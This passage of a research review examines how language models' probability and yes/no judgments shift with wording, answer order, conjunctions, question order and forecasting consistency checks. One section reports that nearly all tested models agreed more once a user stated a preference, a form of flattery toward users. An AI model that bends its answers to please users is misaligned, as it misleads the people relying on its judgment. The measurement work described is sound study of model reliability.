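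The fourth proposal is an even less fair test. It denies that the parents should save their daughter, and a model may reject that without approving of robbery. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with it as endorsing the robbery, and the small models disagreed 97% of the time. The study's main score is the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates over all four proposals, so it reflects changes in content as well as form. It averaged 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for each group of commercial models. Randomness in the replies does not explain the differences in endorsement, since in a smaller test the average score was 0.67 at the usual setting and 0.80 when the models always chose the most probable token.

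### Verdict, word and position

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the possible causes of this bias. The study sent 1.35 million requests about 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some requests asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether the model opposed it. For a judge who takes a side, or who answers at random when undecided, the probabilities of "yes" to these two questions should add up to 1. When the prompt listed "yes" before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" to almost everything, so its probabilities added up to about 0.09.

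Huang then listed "no" first, and the total rose to about 0.51. The shortfall from 1 was therefore 0.91 in one order and 0.49 in the other. Huang attributes the average of the two, 0.70, to the word "no" and half the difference between them, 0.21, to its position at the end. (Some of the data for this model were incomplete, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.)

A model might favor "no" because it tends to deny things, or because it is neutral and so neither approves nor opposes. To test this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant the affirmative answer and which came first. Sonnet 4.5 then affirmed and denied about equally often. A neutral model, or one that tended to deny, would have kept denying under any labels, so Sonnet 4.5's apparent inconsistency about approving and opposing came from a bias toward the word "no" and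 the last option.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with a pull of 0.40 toward "no" and 0.33 toward the last option. It was also the most fragile of the commercial models that Elkins and Chun tested, with a score of 0.71. In their prompts "disagree" always came last, so answer order may explain part of that score.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. With "yes" listed first, its probabilities of "yes" added up to about 0.92, which looks nearly consistent. But when letters labeled the answers, its probabilities of affirming added up to 1.42. It also favored the affirmative answer with other labels, including digits and symbols. A bias toward the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the ordinary format.

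No single correction for order or wording would work for every model. The two Gemini models favored the first option in the yes/no test, while the Claude models with sizable order effects favored the last. Answer order and the words "yes" and "no" cannot explain the totals in *OptimismBench*, because the models replied with numbers. A preference for affirming, like that of GPT-5.6 Luna, is a more plausible explanation.

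Wording affects a model's answer most when it is close to undecided. Huang describes the probability of choosing one of two courses of action as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's underlying preference, from −1 to 1, m is the shift that the wording causes (added in one wording, subtracted in the other), and s is how gradually the answers change as the preference changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, the two wordings give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If θ is 0.8, they give 0.99 and 0.95. The shift is the same in both cases, but on the second question the model looks almost perfectly consistent. A test made up of easy questions will therefore understate how much wording can sway a model. Gemini 3 Flash looked unaffected by wording on average, but it was close to undecided on only three of the dilemmas.

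To measure θ, Huang asked the models to rate each course of action on numerical scales, varying the wording and the direction of the scale. The measured preferences typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the biases in the yes/no answers reached 0.9. Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the replies. The results correlated with the ratings at about 0.87. This is good evidence that the models had fairly stable moral preferences that the yes/no format distorted. It doesn't show whether the same is true of probabilities, since a preference between two courses of action is not an estimate of how likely something is.

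### Synonyms, antonyms and requests for agreement

Paraphrase experiments usually test Rule 2, which requires equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) changed yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, or by adding weaker or stronger phrases that seek agreement. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms were particularly disruptive.

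Replacing a word with its antonym can reverse a question, as when "Is the shop open?" becomes "Is the shop closed?" Rule 1 then applies to the pair instead of Rule 2, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will seem inconsistent even if it understands both words. Other antonyms leave room for a third possibility, since soup can be neither hot nor cold. Still, the difficulty models have with antonyms suggests that the word "not" is not the only source of trouble.

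The tendencies were partly present before post-training, and post-training did not fully remove them. An earlier study by the same group, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after rewording and also found that the effect appears before post-training. Adding a few example questions and answers to the prompt reduced the effect, which suggests that at least some of the inconsistency comes from how the model interprets the task.

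*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested how 106 models respond to requests for agreement. The questions covered 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and asked about both options so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. On average, the models agreed 48% of the time with questions worded like "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

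Older and newer models responded differently to "right?", which the average obscures. Compared with the neutral question, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, though effects this small are mostly within the margin of error. It lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the newer models still agreed less, but much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so part of it was a tendency to answer "yes".

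The result also depends on how the neutral question is worded. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", the models agreed 71% of the time, and "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points on average, in both older and newer models. When the question gave both cats' names, the models agreed only 31% of the time, and "right?" made almost no difference on average. A study with only one neutral wording can therefore find that a phrase raises agreement, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the wording it uses.

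These changes in agreement do not clearly breach Rule 2. A person's preference is relevant to what they should name their cat, and "maybe" can turn the question into whether Luna *might* be better, which could be true of both names. When the newer models resist "right?", they apparently react to the form of the request and don't seem to be discounting the user's preference. Telling a model "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

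### Bets across question formats

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by the arbitrage profit it allowed, meaning the profit a bettor could guarantee with a total stake of one contract. The experiment used 600 sets of related statements, some about invented characters and objects and others about real capitals, mountains and rivers. The sets tested negation, paraphrase, conjunction and chains of comparisons, along with an exploratory test of conditionals. The models answered in three formats: yes/no in Russian, true/false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy calculated the profit from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

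Before running the experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote down a stopping rule. If the median profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, the models were already coherent enough that the larger project, which aimed to train models to be coherent, had no purpose. (The rule was in the author's own dated files, not in a public registry.) The highest median was 0.024, so the rule applied. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for that measure, and then examined the data for incoherence that the median had missed. The lower four rows of this table come from that later analysis, which leaves out the numbered format:

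| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit within a format (registered) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Median miss on Rule 1, Russian | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Median miss on Rule 1, English | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Mean profit across the two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with a profit above 0.25 | 25% | 4% | 13% | 7.5% |

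The median did not reflect these failures because a model can pass most of the tests without understanding the statements. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything gives paraphrases the same probability, never ranks a conjunction above its parts, and accepts every conclusion of a chain of comparisons. It fails only on negation, so its median profit is zero if fewer than half of the sets test negation. The smallest model came close to this behavior on the Russian negation sets. Its median miss there was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, which means that it usually gave a statement and its negation almost the same answer with near certainty.

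The profit on a bet across formats is half the difference in price, because the bettor trades only half a contract on each side. The smallest model's mean profit of 0.151 therefore means that its probabilities differed by an average of 0.30 between the two formats, while the 7B model's mean profit of 0.064 means an average difference of 0.13. For a quarter of the statements, the smallest model's probabilities differed by more than 0.5.

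The cause of these differences is unclear because the two formats differ in both language and answer words. A small model may know less in Russian. *OptimismBench* provides limited evidence that language matters little. Across six languages, a model's total for success and failure typically varied by only 1.5 points, compared with 7.2 points between models. But a total can stay the same while both answers change, and the models in that comparison were mostly much larger. A cleaner test would compare "yes or no" with "true or false" in one language.

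The differences also don't fit the explanation in Dragonevskiy's theorem, that writers with different styles hold different opinions. For the 7B model, the median profit from bets on negations and paraphrases was zero for statements about capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for statements about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 for statements about which of two rivers is longer. Reference works seldom disagree about which of two mountains is higher. The model's uncertainty is a more likely cause, since models of this size have probably learned capitals better than mountain heights. Dragonevskiy notes that finding a pattern like the predicted one after the fact does not test the theorem.

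In a later analysis, Dragonevskiy found that nearly all of the 7B model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, while the 1.5B model's were more moderate. As in Huang's formula, a model's answers can appear consistent on most questions because they are extreme, and still contradict each other badly on the few where its probabilities are near 0.5. The 7B model's low median therefore also does not show that it handles uncertainty coherently.

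Faulty readings of the answers were a further problem. Dragonevskiy found three:

- A Cyrillic letter that labeled one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the first run.
- A prompt template for models that reason before answering used up the position where the answer should have been.
- Answers in the numbered format had little correlation with answers in the other two, and an irrelevant opening sentence could reverse them.

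The experiment excluded cases where the expected answer words received less than half of the probability, but this filter caught none of the three faults. All three showed up as large profits on bets across formats. Such profits can therefore come from either an incoherent model or a faulty reading of its answers, and some of the remaining differences may come from undetected faults.

### Whether the effects shrink in newer models

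Older and newer models can be compared only roughly, because each study used its own questions. GPT-4o missed Rule 1 by more than 10 points in 59% of Freedman and Toni's pairs. GPT-5.4's totals in *OptimismBench* centered on 110%, so about half of them must also have missed by more than 10 points, which suggests little improvement. But GPT-5 satisfied Rule 1 almost perfectly when Imannezhad and colleagues compared it with human judges, so results on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

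Larger models are not reliably more coherent either. In *OptimismBench*, OpenAI's and Google's larger models were somewhat closer to 100% than their smaller ones, but Mistral's was further from it. Anthropic's small model was 6 points too high, and its two larger ones were 5 and 8 points too low. In the ethical dilemmas, Elkins and Chun's score rose from 0.20 for GPT-5.1 to 0.41 for GPT-5.2, but fell from 0.43 for GLM-4.6 to 0.13 for GLM-4.7.

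Some effects of answer format have become much smaller, but others have replaced them. An unbiased model's probabilities of saying "yes" to approving and to opposing would sum to 1. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's summed to 0.09 and Claude Sonnet 5's to 1.07. But when Huang used letters as labels, Sonnet 5's probabilities of affirming summed to 1.26. A test with only "yes" and "no" would have suggested that the newer model had almost no bias.

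No study of stated probabilities has varied the wording as thoroughly as Huang did for moral judgments. Numerical replies rule out effects of answer order and of the word "yes", but *OptimismBench* asked about each outcome in only one wording. If "does not pass" and "fails" receive different probabilities, part of the gap comes from word choice rather than negation. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask about each outcome in several equivalent wordings and check whether the totals exceed 100% with every wording.

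Reasoning before answering has reduced format effects more clearly than moving to newer models has. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total for approving and opposing 0.70 closer to 1, and it cut Elkins and Chun's score for Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind Huang measured, but it was so decisive that the dilemmas were a weak test of how easily wording could sway it. Asking for reasoning does not guarantee it, however. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of requests.

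## Controlled experiments on "or" and "and": the number of alternatives and their order

Most experiments on how language models handle "and" and "or" borrow their designs from psychology. People sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, and they tend to judge an event more probable when the question lists the ways it can happen.

### The human findings

In the best-known design, people read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then choose which of two statements is more probable: "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that 85% chose the longer statement. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks Rule 3 (a conjunction is no more probable than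 either part). Later studies essentially confirmed the finding, though the percentages vary, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018).

Some of those people may not have made a mistake. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the proposal that people understand "and" and "probability" differently from the experimenters. For example, someone who takes the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist can coherently rank it as less probable than the longer one.

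Unpacking an event means listing the ways it can happen. In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found that people gave a higher probability to death by murder when the question mentioned that the killer could be a stranger or an acquaintance, an effect that *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) also tries to model. Tversky and Derek Koehler had already proposed an explanation, support theory, in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that the judged probability of A as against B is

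s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind.

Suppose "the flight will be late" has a support of 3 and "the flight will be on time" has 7. The judged probability of a late flight is 3/10, or 30%. Now suppose people are asked whether the flight will be late "because of weather, a technical fault, a staff shortage or any other cause". "Any other cause" covers whatever the list leaves out, so this is the same event and Rule 2 requires the same answer. But people who read the list think of causes they had not considered. If the support for a late flight rises to 5, its judged probability becomes 5/12, or about 42%.

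*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival explanation based on noise. Suppose someone estimates probabilities by counting remembered flights and misclassifies each one 5% of the time. If 30% of the flights were late, the person will count 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32% as late. If three causes each account for a third of the delays, the person will count 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% for each cause, for a total of 42%. Averaging more answers would not close this gap, because the noise pushes every small probability upward. In this simple form, noise explains why the separate answers add up to more than the single answer, but not why listing the causes within a single question would raise that answer.

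Both explanations imply that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, as people's judgments roughly do. For most of the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested, the two probabilities added up to more than 1, so neither explanation fits those models without changes.

### The Linda problem in language models

Textbooks and articles have repeated the Linda problem for decades, so a model may answer it correctly just because it has seen the answer. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on newly generated problems of the same kind. In one test, the prompt began with a solved example, and the models did better when the example was the original Linda problem than when it was the same problem about "Bob". The name makes no difference to the logic, so the models apparently used "Linda" as a cue to the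 type of problem. Hints such as the name of the fallacy also raised accuracy. This suggests that the models had learned the rule but often failed to apply it unless the prompt contained a cue.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong. The description now states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement. Neither option is a conjunction, and the description guarantees that the second is true. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, still gave the solution to the original puzzle.

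In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the original problem and an edited version with the same structure. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. On the edited version, it gave the correct option an average probability below 3%, meaning the probability that the option is the right choice, not that the statement is true. The researchers note that the contrast does not prove that Jev memorized the original. Jev also solved adapted versions of three other trick questions every time, so unfamiliar wording alone does not make it fail.

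They then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev wrongly chose the conjunction in 54% of replies. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. It was right 52% of the time when the conjunction was the second option and 40% when it was the first, and in two scenarios swapping the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The 15,000 replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from 30 scenarios repeated 500 times each. The results show that Jev's perfect score on the Linda problem is unrepresentative, but they don't show which features cause the errors, because the scenarios differ in subject, plausibility, grammar and language.

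In one problem from Jiang and colleagues, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The models had to say whether he was more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organizations. In 400 problems of this kind, nearly all the models became more accurate when an irrelevant detail, such as learning to play the ukulele, replaced the fitting one. The errors therefore depend on how well the added detail fits the description, as they do in people, and not just on the word "and".

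This is also evidence that string length does not drive the answers. In these questions, the longer option begins with the shorter one, apart from the full stop, so a model that picked the option with the higher string probability would usually pick the shorter one and be right.

Errors were much rarer when Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the probabilities of a conjunction and its parts. In English, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The researchers tested three of these models in ten languages, and the highest rate was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese. The format may explain part of the difference from Jev. A model that assigns two statements about the same probability can give the same number for both without breaking Rule 3, but a forced choice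 doesn't allow a tie.

Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5 for conjunction and disjunction fallacies as well as for Rule 1, and found it more coherent overall than human participants. Its answers still fitted early quantum-probability models of judgment, which are psychological theories that keep Rule 1 exact but allow both fallacies. A language model that is nearly perfect on negation may therefore still break the rules for "and" and "or". In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) combined several such judgments into identities and found human-like deviations from them in older models.

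### Listing more alternatives

String probability and unpacking predict opposite effects when a statement lists possible causes. Adding "because of weather, a technical fault or any other cause" to "the flight will be late" lowers its string probability, but in people such a list raises the judged probability. A test could ask a model for the probability of the short version, the version with the list, and an equally long version that lists nothing, such as "the flight will be late, whatever the cause of the delay turns out to be". If the probability rose only for the version with the list, that would be an unpacking effect. A fall for both long versions would suggest that length is the cause.

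A search of the literature found no such experiment on a language model. The existing evidence is indirect, so it is still unknown whether unpacking raises models' stated probabilities.

Some of the evidence consists of single examples. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026. In a separate chat, it gave an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75%. "At least 70%" is logically a disjunction (between 70% and 75%, or at least 75%), so these answers break Rule 4 by 20 points. The wider event received too little probability, but its wording did not list the alternatives, so the example is weak evidence about unpacking. Ordinary sensitivity to wording may also explain part of the gap, since the same model gave 3% to a conflict between India and Pakistan causing at least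 1,000 deaths and 10% to the death toll reaching "four figures".

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that models attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", and found that they came closer to adding up to 100% than people's numbers do. The paper reports subadditivity in the models' numbers. Psychologists also use that term for unpacking effects, but this result concerns how models interpret the words, not how the description of an event affects its probability.

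The experiment closest to an unpacking test used lists of answer options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Jev classify short texts, such as messages from bank customers. They began with two options, the right label and the most plausible wrong one, and then added a third. When the third option paraphrased the wrong label, the list in effect named the same alternative twice. If Jev had treated the paraphrase as a fully separate option, the average probability of the right label would have fallen from 66% to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, so naming the wrong answer twice raised its total probability by less than 2 points.

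The effect was much larger in two small models that produce probabilities in other ways. If a model treated the paraphrase as a full extra rival, the odds of the right label against both versions of the wrong one combined would halve. Those odds fell by about 10% with Jev and by 43% with Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. They fell by 35% with a Qwen base model, where the researchers directly read the probabilities for the text of each label. How much splitting an alternative raises its total probability therefore depends heavily on how the probabilities are elicited.

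Even irrelevant options changed how Jev divided probability between the two original labels. Adding one unrelated news topic, which itself received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the balance enough to turn a 50–50 split into 55–45, after excluding the variation between identical requests. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical shift was enough to turn 50–50 into about 73–27.

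Rajput and colleagues removed these effects almost completely by asking a separate yes/no question about each option, as one would expect, since each question then mentions only one option. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than offering the whole list.

These results show that the number of listed alternatives can change a model's probabilities, but they do not test support theory. Unpacking is supposed to work by reminding people of causes, and a paraphrase brings no new causes to mind.

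### Repeating an alternative

"She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" is logically equivalent to the same sentence without the final "or France". Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied when people and models still find the repetition natural. They first gave the repeated country two roles, for example by saying that Lucas will move to France or Germany when he is young, or to Italy or France when he is older. People and models then completed a sentence like "He will move to France or Germany or Italy or ...".

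In this context, 72% of people wrote "France", compared with 28% after a plain list that also mentioned France twice. Twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters showed a broadly similar pattern, although the smallest did worse.

The researchers also varied the order of the countries in the context. "Italy or France" and "France or Italy" are equivalent, but the models repeated "France" much less often when the order in the context differed from the order in the sentence they were completing. This sensitivity increased with model size. Order had no significant effect on people. For example, they repeated the country 62% of the time when the last pair was in the matching order and 58% when it was not.

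The order effect in models seems to come from copying. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier stretch of text similar to the current one and help repeat what followed it. In Llama-2-7B, these heads attended strongly to the last "France" in the context when the order matched, and much less when the last pair was reversed.

The experiment measured the probabilities the models assigned to the next word, not to the statement being true. Its strong order effects are therefore evidence only about string probabilities in old, small models. A further test showed that a repeated alternative can carry information. The context linked one "France" to physics and the other to math. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity at one of them into a sentence where "France" was ambiguous, the model became more likely to continue with the corresponding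 subject. A test of length alone would need added words that carry no such information.

### Order within a sentence

"A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is, so Rule 2 requires the same probability for both. In an appendix to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) checked a related quantity. They trained a probe on sentences of the form "x and P", such as "Oslo is in Norway and Paris is in France". Each part can be true, false or neither, and the probe gives a probability to each of the nine combinations.

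The researchers use these to calculate the probability of P given x. They add up the probabilities of the combinations in which x is not false and P is either true or false, then find the share of that total that comes from combinations in which P is true. If the total is 0.8 and the combinations in which P is true contribute 0.6, the result is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The researchers then trained a second probe on sentences of the form "P and x" and calculated the same quantity, and the result changed. The study covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The size of the change varied substantially between models and subjects, but the paper charts only the median change for each model and does not list the figures.

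Dies and colleagues attribute the change to their way of measuring and caution against concluding that the models' beliefs depend on order. A language model processes text from left to right, so the same two statements in a different order produce different internal activity, and nothing in a probe's training requires it to treat both orders alike. Their main measure uses sentences of the form "Given x, P", partly to avoid choosing between two equivalent orders. Training a separate probe for each order may also have added to the difference, and retraining a probe on the original order would have shown how much.

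### Order of questions

Swapping two questions is different from swapping two parts of a sentence, because the first question and its answer become part of the context for the second. So if the order of the questions changes the probabilities, that doesn't necessarily break the coherence rules.

In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him before Al Gore, and 57% did when asked about him after Gore. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers about the two politicians was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. A quantum-probability model of question order predicts that these two shares are equal. This prediction, called the QQ ("quantum question") equality, held closely across 72 sets of human data.

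Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that simple repetition can also produce the equality, so the equality does not establish that the quantum model is right. Suppose people repeat their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answer independently. If the first-position ratings are 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, Clinton's rating after Gore would be 57% and Gore's after Clinton 61%, close to the real figures. The two answers would differ 30% of the time in both orders, which satisfies the equality, although they differed less often in the real data.

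Kang tested the equality on one small model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions, many of them from old surveys. For each pair, Kang measured the probabilities of the answers to the first question, then put each possible answer in the conversation in turn and measured the probabilities of the answers to the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each pair of answers. Five of the 18 question pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02.

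These counts are little help in understanding how the model answers, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that more than half of the probabilities measured for each pair were above 99% or below 1%. The model behaved more like one respondent with fixed answers than like the varied population a poll describes. The equality holds trivially if such a respondent gives the same answers in both orders, but if one answer flips, the difference between the two shares jumps to nearly 1. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year barely helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way remained saturated.

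Swapping the answer labels A and B also changed the difference between the two orders from −0.56 to +0.92 for one pair of questions, and changed the conclusion about whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs with lettered answers.

Rajput and colleagues found that neighboring questions had no effect on Jev. Adding up to 128 other questions to the same request, or moving the question to the end, changed the average probability by less than 0.001. But Jev apparently handles each question in a request separately, whereas Kang's model had its earlier answer in its input.

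## Consistency checks on forecasting systems

People also ask language models to forecast real events, such as elections and product launches. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait for the outcomes, which is slow. The Good Judgment Project, a human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026). Testing a model on past events is faster, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. This problem is nearly unavoidable for ten-year forecasts, since every current model has learned about the last ten years.

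Contradictions between forecasts can be detected immediately. Checking consistency means asking logically related questions separately and comparing the answers with a rule they must satisfy.

### The first checks on forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed these checks for models too capable for people to grade their answers. One test case was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human but occasionally gives badly inconsistent evaluations. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning, yet it moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in about 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.

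For forecasting, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 questions in 1,220 versions. Two of the checks were negation and paraphrase, with four wordings of each question in the paraphrase check. A third covered quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, which cannot get slower between 2028 and 2032. The fourth was Bayes' rule, by which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both products are the probability of "A and B". Each check had its own scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation:

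| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | 31% | 13% |
| One-directional quantities | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve, since GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor on Bayes' rule. Differences in how the checks are scored weaken this argument. The probabilities of a statement and its negation count as a strong violation only if their sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. For example, products of 0.20 and 0.25 would count.

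Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase experiment with the same wording all four times to see how much of the inconsistency was random. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so most came from the rewording.

They also told the models to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 11% to 3% on negation but rose from 13% to 17% on paraphrase, and it did not change significantly on Bayes' rule. A model can apparently improve on one check without becoming more coherent in general.

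### From one question to ten checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the process and put all the checks on a common scale. They started with base questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and 1,000 came from news articles. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so the answers to questions based on them tend to be "yes". To balance this, a model wrote variants with other names or places, such as a question about Ford modeled on one about Tesla.

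GPT-4o then turned the base questions into tuples, small sets of logically related questions. For checks that combine several base questions, a model first rated how relevant the questions were to one another, to avoid conjunctions that nobody would ask about. In a separate request, a model verified the logic of each tuple. For instance, "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not entail "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050", because that also depends on the size of the world's population.

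The forecaster answered every question in a tuple separately, without seeing the others. The ten checks were:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) |
| Consequence | if A entails B, P(A) is no greater than P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
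| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Each forecaster except OpenAI's o1-preview answered 500 tuples per check, 200 based on the forecasting websites and 300 on the news. o1-preview answered 50 per check because it cost more to run.

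### Scoring a contradiction

The first of the two measures is an arbitrage profit. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker that changes its prices as people trade, because at fixed prices a bettor could repeat a winning trade forever. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to p makes a profit of log p − log q if the statement is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it is false.

Suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of a and "not A" a probability of b. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent. If A is true, the bettor's total profit is

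2 log p − log a − log(1 − b),

and if A is false, it is

2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

p / (1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)],

and putting this p back into either expression gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a and b add up to 1, the sum of the square roots is 1 and the profit is zero. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is √0.20 + √0.30 = 0.995, and the profit is about 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is √0.8811 + √0.0011 = 0.972, and the profit is about 0.057.

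Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so the scale Fluri and colleagues used for negation would score them equally. The arbitrage measure scores the second pair nearly six times as high because it is sensitive to odds. A probability of 0.01 for "not A" implies odds of 99 to 1 in favor of A, while 0.89 for A implies only about 8 to 1. The implied odds in the first pair are much closer, at 1 to 1 and 2 to 3.

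Forecasts are never perfectly stable, so Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure only if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit when A gets 0.5 and "not A" gets 0.6. This threshold allows smaller errors when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If "not A" gets 0.01, the tuple fails when A gets less than about 0.96, only 3 percentage points below the consistent value of 0.99.

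The second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the miss with the error one would expect from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by sampling. This imaginary forecaster simulates the world many times and reports how often the event happens. Its error is largest for probabilities near 0.5. For negation, the score is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The score is 0.14 for 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.30 for 0.89 and 0.01. A tuple fails above 0.129, a level that a coherent forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time.

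Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to make this test about as strict as the arbitrage test, rather than estimating it from the variation in any model's answers. A failure on either test may therefore come from random variation between replies, sensitivity to wording or a lasting contradiction.

### Results for models from 2024

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation tuples and 56% of the paraphrase tuples based on questions from the forecasting websites. On the news questions, it failed 52% and 53%, respectively.

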